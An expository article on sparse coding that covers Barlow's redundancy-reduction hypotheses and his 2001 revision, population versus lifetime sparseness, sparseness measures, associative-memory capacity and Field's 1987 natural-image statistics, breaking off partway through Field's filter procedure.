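# Sparse coding from Barlow to Field, and its later use in sparse autoencoders

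## What does it mean for a code to be sparse?

Sparse coding is a way of representing information in which each input strongly activates only a few units out of many, with different units active for different inputs. The units may be neurons in a brain or numbers in a computer program. The idea developed in the study of vision. Between 1961 and 1972, Horace Barlow argued that the brain describes a scene with few active neurons. David Field measured how well such a description suits photographs of natural scenes in 1987 and 1994, and in 1996 Bruno Olshausen and Field published an algorithm that learns a sparse code from images. Researchers now use a related method, the sparse autoencoder, to look for interpretable features inside artificial neural networks. Writers have used "sparse" in more than one sense, and several disagreements in the field result from this difference.

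### Neurons, receptive fields and Gabor functions

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical impulses, called spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes in a short period. In *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, Rolls and Treves (2011) conclude from a long series of recordings that neurons in the primate cortex carry most of their information in their firing rates and relatively little in the exact timing of spikes. Models of vision therefore usually reduce a neuron's response to an image to a single number.

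A visual neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light that drives it and the place in the visual field where that pattern must fall. The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Földiák (2002) writes in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* that many V1 neurons respond strongly only to a line, an edge or a striped grating in one small region, and only when the orientation and width of the stripes fall within a fairly narrow range. A simple cell is a V1 neuron whose response is roughly linear, meaning that it is close to a weighted sum of the light at each point, with positive weights where light excites the cell and negative weights where light suppresses it.

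The spatial frequency of a grating is its number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, so fine stripes have a high frequency. A Gabor function is a grating that fades out with distance from a centre. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, writes the version with vertical stripes as

$$g(x,y) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{x^2}{2(\Delta W)^2} + \frac{y^2}{2(\Delta L)^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x + \theta)$$

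The cosine term describes the grating, with frequency f and phase θ, which sets the position of the stripes. The exponential term describes how the grating fades, with width ΔW across the stripes and length ΔL along them. *Natural Images* (Graham and Field, 2009) credits Marcelja with first noticing, in 1980, that V1 receptive fields resemble these functions. Later measurements supported the match as a good first approximation.

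A Gabor function responds to a band of frequencies around f. Its bandwidth in octaves is log₂(f₁/f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies above and below the peak at which the response falls to half its maximum. A cell tuned from 4 to 8 cycles per degree and a cell tuned from 8 to 16 both have a bandwidth of one octave. Shrinking the function in space widens its band. The limits are a single pixel, which is confined to a point and responds to every frequency, and a grating that fills the whole picture and responds to only one.

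### Redundancy

Redundancy is the gap between the information a set of signals could carry and the information it actually carries. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 256 grey levels could carry 512 bits, and patches of random noise do. According to estimates that Graham and Field report, natural patches carry only about 40 percent of that, or roughly 205 bits, because their pixels are partly predictable.

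The regularities behind this gap come in several orders. First-order redundancy occurs within a single signal when some of its values are more common than others. Pairwise redundancy is correlation between two signals, such as the similar brightness of neighbouring pixels. Higher-order redundancy is the structure that remains after all the correlations are accounted for, such as the way many pixels line up along an edge. Graham and Field estimate that pairwise redundancy makes up only about 40 percent of the total in 8 by 8 natural patches. In 1987 Field counted correlations between neighbouring pixels as higher-order, but Simoncelli and Olshausen, in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (2001), use the term only for statistics beyond correlation.

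### Local, dense and sparse codes

In a local code, each item has its own unit, as each letter has its own key on a keyboard. With 100 units that are either on or off, and only one on at a time, a local code can represent 100 items, or 6.6 bits. If any combination of units can be on, the same 100 units can form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns (about 10³⁰), or 100 bits. About half the units are on in a typical pattern, so the code is dense. Földiák gives ASCII, the code for computer characters, as an example of a dense code.

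A sparse code lies between these. If exactly five of the 100 units are on, the number of patterns is

$$\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

or about 26 bits. Going from one active unit to five has multiplied the number of items by 750,000 while 95 units stay silent.

Keeping most units inactive makes learning easier and reduces interference. In a local code, nothing learned about one item carries over to another, because no two items share a unit. In a dense code, almost all items share units, so new associations disturb old ones, and decoding an item requires reading the whole population. Sparse patterns overlap a little, which allows some generalisation, and several can be present at once before their combined active units start to match the patterns of absent items. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, analysed networks that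 recover a whole stored pattern from a part of it. When the fraction a of active units is small, the number of patterns such a network can store grows in proportion to 1/(a ln(1/a)), though each pattern then holds less information.

A sparse code needs more units than a dense code to carry the same information. The five-in-100 code carries 26 of a possible 100 bits, so it is highly redundant. Nearly all of that redundancy is first-order, meaning that it comes from each unit being off 95 percent of the time. Carrying the full 100 bits with 5 percent of units active would take about 350 units. Földiák notes that V1 has roughly a hundred times as many neurons as there are fibres in the optic nerve, which would leave ample room for such an expansion.

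### Two senses of sparseness

A code has population sparseness when few of its units are active for any one input, and a unit has lifetime sparseness when it is active for few of the inputs it receives. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, trace the two terms to a 2001 paper by Ben Willmore and David Tolhurst, who observed that the literature had used "sparse" for both. Three toy codes, each with four on-off units and four images, show that a code can be sparse in one sense but not the other.

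| | Code A, units 1 to 4 | Code B, units 1 to 4 | Code C, units 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| Image 2 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Image 3 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Image 4 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |

In code A, each unit is on for one image in four, so each has lifetime sparseness. But the units are perfectly correlated, a case that Foldiak and Endres raise, so image 1 turns on the entire population. In code B, each image turns on one unit in four, which is population sparseness, but it is always unit 1, so the output is the same for every image. Only code C has both properties. All three codes have an average activity of four entries in sixteen, and for on-off units, averaging over rows or columns gives the same result because both count the same entries. An average activity ratio therefore cannot distinguish the three codes.

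Willmore and Tolhurst showed that the distinction matters for realistic codes. They measured the population sparseness of several biologically inspired codes in three ways, which agreed closely. The lifetime kurtosis of the units (a measure of how peaked and heavy-tailed their responses are) was uncorrelated with population sparseness. Gabor-like codes had rather low population sparseness, although many researchers had assumed they were sparse in this sense because their lifetime kurtosis is high. Principal components analysis, which describes data along perpendicular axes ranked by how much of the variation each one captures, had the highest population sparseness.

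That odd-looking result makes sense when compared with code B. In natural images a few principal components capture most of the variation, so the same few units probably give the large responses to nearly every image. Most advocates of sparse coding want population sparseness, but they also want activity to be spread across the units over many images. Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst, in *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding*, called this second property dispersal, and needed a measure of it to clearly distinguish principal components from the code that Olshausen and Field's algorithm learns.

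The two senses agree under some conditions. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, treated them as equivalent on the assumption that the stimuli activate neurons evenly across the network. Their 2011 review gives a related condition, that the responses of different neurons be uncorrelated, and cites recordings from 29 neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area concerned with objects and faces. Average population and lifetime sparseness were the same over 20 stimuli, but the experimenters had first scaled every neuron to the same mean rate, which removes one of the main ways the two can differ. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, analyzed the responses of 674 neurons to 806 photographs and found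 population sparseness higher than the selectivity of single neurons. An experimenter who records one neuron at a time sees only how that neuron responds across stimuli, which is why so much of the evidence about brains concerns lifetime sparseness.

### Measures of sparseness

Real responses are graded, so counting active units requires choosing a threshold for "active". Most measures of sparseness need no threshold because they describe the shape of the distribution of responses. The same formula gives population sparseness when applied to the responses of all units to one input, and lifetime sparseness when applied to the responses of one unit to all inputs.

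Kurtosis is the fourth moment of a distribution divided by its squared variance:

$$k = \frac{E[(x-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(x-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

Here μ is the mean and E denotes an average. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a distribution with a sharp peak and heavy tails has more. (Some authors subtract 3, so that the Gaussian scores 0.) Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, used it as his measure of sparseness. A simple case shows why it might serve. Let a coefficient, the number a model assigns to one unit for one input, equal plus or minus 1 with probability p, the two signs being equally likely, and otherwise 0. The mean is 0. The square and the fourth power are both 1 whenever the coefficient is nonzero, so both moments equal p, and

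$$k = \frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}$$

At p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 10. At p = 1/3 it is 3, the same as for a Gaussian, although a Gaussian coefficient is practically never exactly zero.

Kurtosis is a poorer guide for real neurons, which cannot fire at negative rates. A unit that equals 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1−p)) − 3. This is 8.1 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, so a unit that is on 90% of the time gets the same score as one that is on 10% of the time. For this sort of reason, Foldiak and Endres doubt that kurtosis is a sensible measure for non-negative responses.

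The Treves-Rolls index suits firing rates better. For n rates r₁ to rₙ it is the squared mean rate divided by the mean squared rate:

$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2/n}$$

The Treves-Rolls index, a, is the square of the mean firing rate divided by the mean of the squared rates. For on-off units it equals the fraction that are on, so low values mean sparse. A neuron that fires at 20, 0, 0 and 0 spikes per second to four images has an index of 0.25, and one that fires at 8, 6, 4 and 2, with the same mean, has an index of 0.83. An exponential distribution of rates gives 0.5. Many papers use Vinje and Gallant's rescaled version, (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n), which ranges from 0 for equal responses to 1 for a single active unit. The index is sensitive to background firing. Rolls and Treves describe a face-selective neuron whose index was 0.69 for its raw rates to 68 images and 0.19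 after they subtracted its spontaneous rate of 20 spikes per second.

Algorithms that learn sparse codes usually rely on two simpler quantities, both of which are low when a code is sparse: L0, the number of nonzero coefficients, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. The coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same sum of squares, 4, but the first set has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 2, while the second has an L0 of 4 and an L1 of 4. Minimising L1 therefore favours concentrating a given sum of squares in a few coefficients, which minimising the sum of squares itself would not do. L1 is also easier to minimise than L0, because it changes gradually as a coefficient shrinks to zero, whereas L0 jumps. But halving every coefficient halves L1 and leaves L0 unchanged, so a penalty on L1 discourages large coefficients as well as numerous ones. Both quantities are lowest when every coefficient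 is zero, so a learning algorithm has to combine either one with a second requirement, usually that the input can be reconstructed from the coefficients.

Scores on any of these measures are hard to compare between studies. Willmore and colleagues found that common ways of preprocessing the images, such as taking the logarithm of the light intensities, strongly changed how sparse the codes were, and that small principal-component filters appeared sparser than large ones.

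### Sparse for which inputs?

A code is sparse only relative to a class of inputs. Field showed this with two kinds of artificial picture. In the first, dots fall at random on 1 percent of the pixels. A code with one unit per pixel needs only 1 percent of its coefficients to represent the dots. The Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of gratings that each cover the whole picture, needs nearly all of its coefficients. The second kind is a sum of ten gratings. The Fourier transform needs only 10 of its 65,536 coefficients to represent it, while the pixel code needs a high proportion of its coefficients.

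The counting argument shows that no code can be sparse for every input. A set of 100 on-off inputs can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, too many for 75 million sparse patterns to distinguish. Graham writes in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* that a code that is sparse for one kind of input is inefficient for other kinds. Any output can be made to look sparse, for example by silencing all but the five strongest units, but this only throws information away if the inputs lack the right structure. Random noise with independent Gaussian pixels is the extreme case. Every weighted sum of its pixels is also Gaussian, so no linear code can raise the kurtosis above 3.

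## What did Barlow argue, and what did he later take back?

Horace Barlow, a Cambridge physiologist who recorded from the retinas of frogs, cats and rabbits, came to sparse codes by asking what the early stages of the senses are for. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) compared physiologists to people examining a wing without knowing that birds fly. They could describe the feathers and muscles correctly without understanding what the wing is for.

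He offered three hypotheses about sensory relays, the places where one set of nerve cells passes signals to the next.

- Relays detect "passwords", meaning stimuli that call for a particular response. A frog snaps at small moving objects and dives away from large ones, and Barlow suspected that some cells in its retina pick out things worth snapping at.
- Relays are filters, which other parts of the nervous system can adjust.
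- Relays recode messages so that redundancy falls and little information is lost.

Barlow thought all three hypotheses might be true, but he spent most of the paper on recoding. A recoding relay keeps nearly all of its input, while password detectors and filters discard much of it. This difference matters for his later argument because much of his evidence concerned cells that look like password detectors.

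The recoding hypothesis took its definitions of information and redundancy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The psychologist Fred Attneave had already applied them to vision in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954). He divided a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk into 4,000 cells and asked people to guess the colour of each cell in turn, from three choices. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors. Six people made between 13 and 26 errors each, mostly where an edge began or changed direction. Attneave estimated that the picture was 97.5 to 99.5 percent redundant, though a drawing with three flat colours is far more predictable than a photograph.

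Attneave also argued that the brain has to exploit redundancy. If each of the four million cones in a retina is either firing or not, the retina has about 10^1,200,000 possible states, and no brain could have a separate neuron for each. He concluded that a major function of perception is to encode the input more compactly than the receptors do.

### Economy of impulses

To make recoding precise, Barlow treated a nerve pathway as a noiseless channel of F fibres. Time is divided into R intervals per second, and in each interval a fibre either carries an impulse or does not. If a fibre carries I impulses per second on average, the capacity of the pathway in bits per second is

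$$C = -FR\left[\frac{I}{R}\log_2\frac{I}{R} + \left(1-\frac{I}{R}\right)\log_2\left(1-\frac{I}{R}\right)\right]$$

Barlow expressed redundancy as a fraction of this capacity. Capacity is greatest when fibres fire in half of the intervals, and real fibres fire less often than that. So a relay that keeps its information and its number of fibres can reduce redundancy only by lowering the average firing rate. Barlow called this "economy of impulses". A relay achieves it by giving the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses.

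He illustrated the rule with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. There are 24 ways to match the four input states to the four output states without losing information. Suppose both inputs fire infrequently and B hardly ever fires without A. The frequencies below are invented, but they fit his description.

| Input | Times in 1,000 intervals | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 900 | Neither fires |
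| A and B | 70 | Y alone |
| A alone | 28 | X alone |
| B alone | 2 | X and Y |

Inputs A and B use 170 impulses, and outputs X and Y use 102. Y fires exactly when B does, but X fires when A and B differ, and studying the response to either input alone would not reveal that relation. Barlow predicted that real relays would also have outputs for rather complex features, that they would respond less to usual stimuli, and that their codes would change when the statistics of the input changed.

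How much redundancy the recoding removes depends on the definition of capacity. Under Barlow's formula, where capacity depends on the average firing rate, redundancy falls from 32 percent to 2 percent. If capacity is instead the most that two on-off fibres could carry, 2 bits per interval, redundancy is 72 percent both before and after. Barlow's change of mind forty years later depended partly on this choice of definition.

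The formula also implies that spreading the same information over more fibres reduces the total number of impulses as well as the rate in each fibre. Moving the 100 bits of the earlier example from 100 units to 350 cuts the impulses from about 50 to about 18. The sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, so Barlow speculated that a very few active cells, perhaps only one at any instant, might represent everything a person is currently sensing. He conceded that this seems "a monstrous suggestion" and defended it by comparison with writing. A skilled writer evokes a complex scene with perhaps four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, which is at most 53 bits per second. One impulse every tenth of a second, from any of a million cells, could carry about 200 bits per second, with each cell firing roughly once a day.

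### The five dogmas of 1972

Barlow re-examined economy of impulses in 1969, after a decade of new recordings. That year, his *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* described cells in the rabbit's retina that respond much more when a spot moves in one direction than when it moves back. The cells kept this preference despite large changes in background light, and even when the spot was darker than the background instead of brighter. He called the pattern that drives such a cell its trigger feature. He thought the hard part of recognising a pattern is to avoid responding to the many stimuli that share only some of its features. He and William Levick proposed that inhibitory cells block those responses.

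These findings fed into his 1972 paper, *Single Units and Sensation*, which proposed five "speculative dogmas". Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces them, and in paraphrase they are:

1. Understanding the nervous system requires studying how individual cells interact, and not some larger or smaller unit.
2. The sensory system aims at as complete a representation of the stimulus as possible with the minimum number of active neurons.
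3. Development and experience both match trigger features to the redundant patterns in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the very numerous high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word names.
5. A high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Between 1961 and 1972, Barlow changed what he thought the nervous system keeps low, from the number of impulses to the number of active neurons. The second dogma therefore concerns population sparseness. It does not limit the total number of neurons, which the fourth dogma assumes is very large.

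The second and fourth dogmas are the core of the case for sparse coding. The argument is roughly that the world is redundant, so certain patterns keep recurring, and neurons come to respond to them. Higher levels have many neurons, which can cover many patterns, each more complex than those at the level below. One active neuron can then replace many lower-level ones, so a few are enough to describe a scene. No other part of the brain uses these neurons' activity to produce perception, so perception corresponds to that activity itself.

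Barlow had good evidence that single neurons can be selective. To support a hierarchy, he could cite David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's proposal that cells in the cat's visual cortex combine the outputs of simpler cells. But he had much less evidence that a few neurons can give a complete description. Recordings from one cell at a time bear on lifetime sparseness, whereas the second dogma concerns population sparseness. Completeness is also doubtful on this evidence. A cell that signals direction regardless of brightness discards information about brightness. If the brain keeps that information, other cells must carry it, and they add to the number needed for a complete description.

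The fifth dogma comes from a calculation in the 1969 work. If a cell usually absorbs 10 quanta of light in an interval, it would absorb 20 or more by chance about 3 times in 1,000. If it usually absorbs 100, it would absorb 110 or more by chance about 17 times in 100. The same ten extra quanta are therefore much stronger evidence in the first case that the light has changed. Barlow compared this measure of evidence with the responses of cells in the cat's retina and found some resemblance, although the responses levelled off at about 100 impulses per second. The coefficients in later sparse-coding models usually represent how much of a pattern the image contains, rather than the strength of the evidence for it.

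In a passage that Information Philosopher quotes, the vision theorist David Marr agreed with the first dogma that nothing else looks at what the cells are doing, but objected that the dogma omits the computational theory. By this he meant an account of what a system computes and why. This criticism applies less to the second dogma, which does propose a goal.

### Cardinal cells and grandmother cells

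Barlow's 1972 paper argued against the idea of one neuron per object, but readers have often taken it as a defence of that idea. Rolls and Tovee (1995), for example, cite it for "local" or grandmother cell encoding.

The name "grandmother cell" comes from a story that the physiologist Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, which Gross (2002) reprints in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*. In the story, a surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a patient's mother, however she appears, and removes them. The patient still understands what a mother is but no longer has any concept of his own mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons.

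William James had a more extreme idea in 1890, when he wrote of a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached. Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940 in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. Barlow called the cells in his own proposal "cardinal" cells, because cardinals rank below popes and there are more of them. According to Gross, Barlow thought that one cell could not represent the many dimensions of a visual percept. Sejnowski (2021), in *Horace Barlow*, reports that Barlow wanted a population of cardinal cells to represent each object.

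Lettvin's surgeon had to remove 18,000 cells, so the number of active cells does not by itself distinguish the two views. Those cells all had the same meaning, so they worked as a single unit with many spares. Cardinal cells have different meanings, which combine like words in a sentence, so they can represent far more things than there are cells.

Recordings from face-selective neurons fit the cardinal view better than the grandmother-cell view. Gross's laboratory first reported such cells in monkeys around 1970, and many people took them for grandmother cells. But Gross notes that even the most selective of them usually respond to several faces. Rolls and Treves report that 77 percent of the neurons in one sample distinguished between faces, and that each had its own pattern of responses across the set. Identifying a face would therefore require several neurons. These findings rule out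 a strict grandmother code for these cells, but they do not establish how small the active group is.

### The argument from memory

A separate argument for sparse codes concerns storage and would hold even if the input had no redundancy. David Willshaw and colleagues described a simple case in 1969. Their network links pairs of patterns, such as the sight of a food and its taste. Every input line meets every output cell at a synapse, which is either on or off. To store a pair, the network switches on each synapse where an active input line meets an active output cell. During recall, an output cell fires if all the active input lines reach it through synapses that are on.

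If a fraction a of the units is active in each pattern, one pair switches on a fraction a² of the synapses. After p random pairs, the fraction switched on is

$$1-(1-a^2)^p$$

About 63 percent of the synapses are on when p reaches 1/a² and a is small. Storing many more pairs switches on nearly all of them, which makes the patterns indistinguishable. Rolls and Treves therefore give 1/a² as the approximate limit, which is 4 pairs when half the units are active and 400 when 5 percent are. This limit assumes that enough input lines are active to make accidental matches rare. If 5 percent of 1,000 lines are active, a cell that should stay silent will almost never have the synapses from all 50 active lines on by chance. With 100 lines, only 5 are active, and at the limit such a cell fires wrongly about one time in ten. Patterns can therefore be too sparse for this kind of memory. Günther Palm later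 analysed how much information these networks can hold.

The advantage does not hold in every case. Rolls and Treves compared several combinations of output cell and learning rule. In their comparison, N is the number of input lines, and a Hebb rule strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides are active together.

| Output cells | Learning rule | Effect of sparse input patterns |
|---|---|---|
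| Linear | Hebb | Helps: about 1/a patterns without interference |
| Linear | Hebb, with the average input rate subtracted | No advantage: up to N patterns at any sparseness |
| With a threshold | Hebb | Helps: capacity grows as 1/a² |
| With a threshold | Hebb, with the average input rate subtracted | Helps: capacity can exceed N if outputs are sparse too |
| With a threshold | Willshaw's on-off synapses | Helps: capacity up to about 1/a² |

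Firing rates are never negative, so under the plain Hebb rule two patterns avoid interfering only if they share no active lines. The second row is an exception because subtracting the average rate makes some contributions negative, and these can cancel the effect of shared lines. Sparseness is then no longer needed to prevent interference. Real neurons have thresholds, which favours the sparse side of the table. But the table counts distinguishable patterns, and the total information stored can depend on sparseness quite differently.

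The argument also applies only to the signals that address a memory, so it gives no reason for V1 to be sparse unless V1 feeds such a memory directly. Rolls and Treves found a pattern consistent with this in the monkey's taste system. They used an index that is 1 for a neuron responding equally to all six test tastes and 0 for a neuron responding to only one. The index averaged 0.87 at the first relay in the brainstem, 0.67 and 0.56 in two areas of taste cortex, and 0.39 in the orbitofrontal cortex, where taste signals meet smell and vision. Tuning was finest where the brain could use it to form associations, as the theory predicts, but six tastes are a small sample and other explanations for the finer tuning are possible.

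### Minimum-entropy codes

In 1989 Barlow returned to recoding with T. P. Kaushal and G. J. Mitchison, in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*. They looked for a reversible code whose units have the smallest possible total entropy when each is measured separately. The entropy of an on-off unit is its average information, and it depends only on the probability p that the unit is on:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

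The sum of these separate entropies is never less than the entropy H of the whole message. The two are equal only when the units are statistically independent, in which case the code is called factorial. In the two-fibre example, H is 0.57 bits, but the entropies of A and B add up to 0.84 bits because the two fibres carry some of the same information. The entropies of X and Y add up to 0.57 bits, so this recoding is almost perfectly factorial.

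Minimum entropy and sparseness are related goals, because a unit that is on less than half the time loses entropy as it turns on less often. But they differ, because entropy, like kurtosis, is the same for a unit that is on 90 percent of the time as for one that is on 10 percent of the time, though only the second is sparse. The best code is also very hard to find, because the number of possible codes grows so quickly. Two on-off inputs allow 24 reversible codes, three allow 40,320, and seven allow about 10²¹⁵.

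### The reversal of 2001

Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, wrote that he and Attneave had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to emphasise compression. One reason was that V1 has far more neurons than the optic nerves have fibres. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while V1 alone has probably about a billion neurons, or some 500 per fibre, compared with Földiák's rough figure of a hundred. The extra neurons increase the capacity to carry information, but V1 cannot add information about the scene beyond what the optic nerves deliver, so redundancy must rise.

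Barlow had once hoped to avoid this conclusion through the 1961 formula, in which rarely active neurons have little capacity. But if every optic nerve fibre worked at full capacity, 500 times as many cortical neurons would have the same total capacity only if each fired in about one interval in 7,000. At lower optic nerve rates, they would have to fire even less often. Barlow noted that estimates of cortical firing rates had risen once experimenters recorded from animals without anaesthesia, and he found no convincing evidence for a large reserve of nearly silent cells.

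His other reason was that a compressed code would be bad for learning. Removing redundancy typically produces a dense code. To learn what predicts food, an animal has to estimate how often various events occur, and a dense code makes them hard to count. Suppose an event activates five units, each of which is also active for half of all other inputs. After 10,000 inputs, each unit has been active about 5,000 times, give or take 50, so the counts look almost the same whether the event occurred 10 times or 20. The brain could correct for the average overlap, but it could not remove the random variation.

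In a paper published the same year, A. R. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow calculated how many more units are needed to count inputs than to tell them apart. It takes only log₂ R on-off units to tell R different inputs apart, so ten units can distinguish 1,024 inputs. Their simpler model needed about R units to count them reliably and efficiently, or roughly a thousand in this example. A model with modifiable connections among the units needed fewer, but still many more than log₂ R.

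This result favours the kind of code that Barlow had rejected in 1972, since a local code also uses R units for R inputs. Barlow did not adopt a fully local code, noting that overlap does harm only between inputs that the animal must distinguish. Where the same response suits both inputs, overlap lets the animal generalise. The argument also assumes that the brain estimates frequencies from the activity of individual units. This seems plausible for simple learning, but the calculation does not test it.

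Barlow proposed that the brain should make hidden redundancy manifest instead of compressing it, a view close to Field's in 1994. Redundancy is hidden when it lies in the relations between units, and manifest when it shows in how often each unit is active. In the two-fibre example, A fires 98 times in 1,000 and B fires 72 times. If they were independent, they would coincide about 7 times, but they coincide 70 times. After recoding, X fires 30 times and Y 72 times. Independence would give 2.2 coincidences, and there are 2. Because capacity is fixed at 2 bits, the recoding has removed no redundancy, but almost all of it now shows in the firing rates of X and Y.

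Barlow kept much of his 1972 view. He gave up the idea of economy in the number of neurons but kept economy in the number of active ones, which other researchers had justified separately by the energy that impulses use. He still liked the idea of very sparse representations with little overlap. A unit that is active 1 percent of the time conveys 6.6 bits when it fires, and an animal choosing a path needs a few such signals more than thousands of minor details.

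Barlow left two difficulties unresolved. First, a factorial code for millions of inputs would be very hard to find, and he thought the brain could approach one only in stages. Second, his two aims of 2001 conflict. Units that tend not to be active together overlap less, which makes events easier to count, but this tendency is a statistical dependence, so it adds redundancy. Barlow therefore doubted that Shannon's redundancy was the right quantity to measure in the brain, and suggested that reducing overlap might be the better goal.

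## What did Field find in natural scenes in 1987?

By the early 1980s, vision scientists could describe what simple cells respond to. Marcelja's comparison with Gabor functions had held up, and Graham and Field credit Watson (1983) and Daugman (1985) with early models in which an array of such filters represents a whole image. But neither the comparison nor the models explained why a brain would use these filters rather than others.

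Simple cells in V1 respond to too wide a band of frequencies, and to too small a region, to perform a Fourier transform, as some researchers thought they did. Recordings also did not support edge detection as a general description of the cells. Daugman had pointed out that Gabor functions fill space and frequency together with very little overlap. Field, then at Cambridge, objected that this is true whatever the images are like. The efficiency of a code depends on its goal and on the images it has to represent, and a Gabor code is a poor choice for many kinds of image. Theories of V1 rested mainly on responses to gratings, checkerboards, long edges and random dots. Many researchers seem to have assumed that natural scenes vary too much to have statistics in common, and Field set out to test that assumption.

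### The 1/f spectrum

Field used six black-and-white photographs of scenes in England and Greece, none of which contained buildings or roads. A scanner turned each negative into an image of 256 by 256 pixels. He corrected for the blur of the lens and film by photographing a point of light, then used the Fourier transform to find the amplitude at each spatial frequency.

In all six pictures, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so a grating with twice the frequency had on average about half the amplitude. Power is the square of amplitude, so it fell roughly as 1/f². White noise, in which each pixel is random, has a flat spectrum by contrast.

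Others reported the power law before Field. According to Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, Deriugin found it in television signals in 1957, and Cohen and colleagues rediscovered it in 1978. Burton and Moorhead found it in colour photographs of terrain in the same year as Field. Field added an argument about why the law should hold and what it means for a visual code.

The argument starts from scale invariance, the idea that scenes have the same statistics at every viewing distance. Suppose a viewer steps back until a surface is *a* times as far away. Everything on it looks smaller, so the contrast energy that lay between frequencies f₀ and nf₀ moves to the band between af₀ and anf₀. For the statistics to stay the same, the energy between f₀ and nf₀ must be the same for every f₀.

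Let g(f) be the power at frequency f. Gratings can be laid out on a plane, with distance from the centre for frequency and angle for orientation. Those of frequency f then lie on a circle of circumference 2πf, and the condition becomes

$$\int_{f_0}^{nf_0} g(f)\,2\pi f\,df = K$$

where K may depend on n but not on f₀. Differentiating both sides with respect to f₀ gives

$$n^2 g(nf_0) = g(f_0)$$

This has to hold for every n and every f₀, and the only function that satisfies it is

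$$g(f) = \frac{k}{f^2}$$

with k a constant. Putting this back into the integral gives an energy of 2πk ln 2 for every octave, whether it runs from 2 to 4 cycles per degree or from 4 to 8. Each grating in the higher octave has a quarter of the power, but the higher octave covers four times the area of the plane. When Field plotted the energy per octave, his pictures varied, but no octave had consistently more energy than the others.

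Scale invariance is plausible because, as Ruderman notes, objects can be at any distance and so appear at any size. But it holds only as a rough average. Field expected images of grass or the night sky to be exceptions, and Graham and Field later put the typical exponent at about 1.2 instead of 1. With that exponent, each octave has about 24 percent less energy than the one below it.

The spectrum also leaves out a great deal of a scene's structure, because it contains only the information in the correlations between pairs of pixels. Graham and Field show a picture of noise that has the same 1/f spectrum as a natural scene but looks nothing like one. Like noise with independent pixels, this picture is Gaussian, so no linear code can be sparse for it. In his second measurement, Field looked for structure that does allow a sparse code.

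### Filter banks of a fixed size

Field compared many codes built from Gabor filters. He called a filter at a single location a sensor, and an array of sensors with the same frequency and orientation a channel. A code is a complete set of channels.

Eighteen brightness values fully describe a row of 18 pixels, and so do the amplitudes of 9 sine and 9 cosine gratings. A code made of Gabor filters must divide the same total among its channels. Large, narrow-band filters give it many channels with few sensors in each, and small, broadband filters do the reverse.

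A sensor's width sets its frequency bandwidth, and its length sets its orientation bandwidth. Doubling both bandwidths makes each sensor half as wide and half as long, so four times as many fit into a channel. But only a quarter as many channels are needed to cover the plane of gratings, so the total number of sensors stays the same. Every code in the comparison has about as many sensors as the picture has pixels, 65,536 for a full picture, so no code can look sparse merely because it includes extra sensors that rarely respond.

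Within each code, all the channels had the same bandwidth in octaves. If power falls as 1/f², as in Field's first measurement, such channels all receive about the same energy, so their responses have about the same variance. If scenes are also statistically alike at every position, each sensor carries about the same amount of information on average. Field pointed out that this is not enough to make a code efficient, because information is also spread evenly across individual pixels. Codes can still differ in whether a given variance comes from many moderate responses or from a few large ones.

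One complication is that a Gabor filter's response to a grating swings between positive and negative as the filter moves across the stripes. It passes through zero even where the grating is strong, which would make some sensors look inactive for no interesting reason. Field therefore placed two sensors at each position, with phases 90 degrees apart, and combined their responses R and I into an envelope:

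$$E = \sqrt{R^2 + I^2}$$

The envelope stays roughly constant as the pair moves across a grating. The pairing had some physiological support, since Pollen and Ronner had found in 1981 that neighbouring simple cells often differ in phase by 90 degrees. But Field also noticed that the envelope behaves rather like a complex cell, a V1 neuron that responds to a grating wherever its stripes fall. His measurements of sparseness therefore describe pairs of model simple cells, not single ones.

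For each code, the procedure was as follows.

1. Filter the picture through every channel, by multiplying its Fourier transform by the channel's frequency response and transforming back.
2. Sample each filtered picture at a spacing proportional to the size of the sensors.
3. Compute the envelope at each sampled position.
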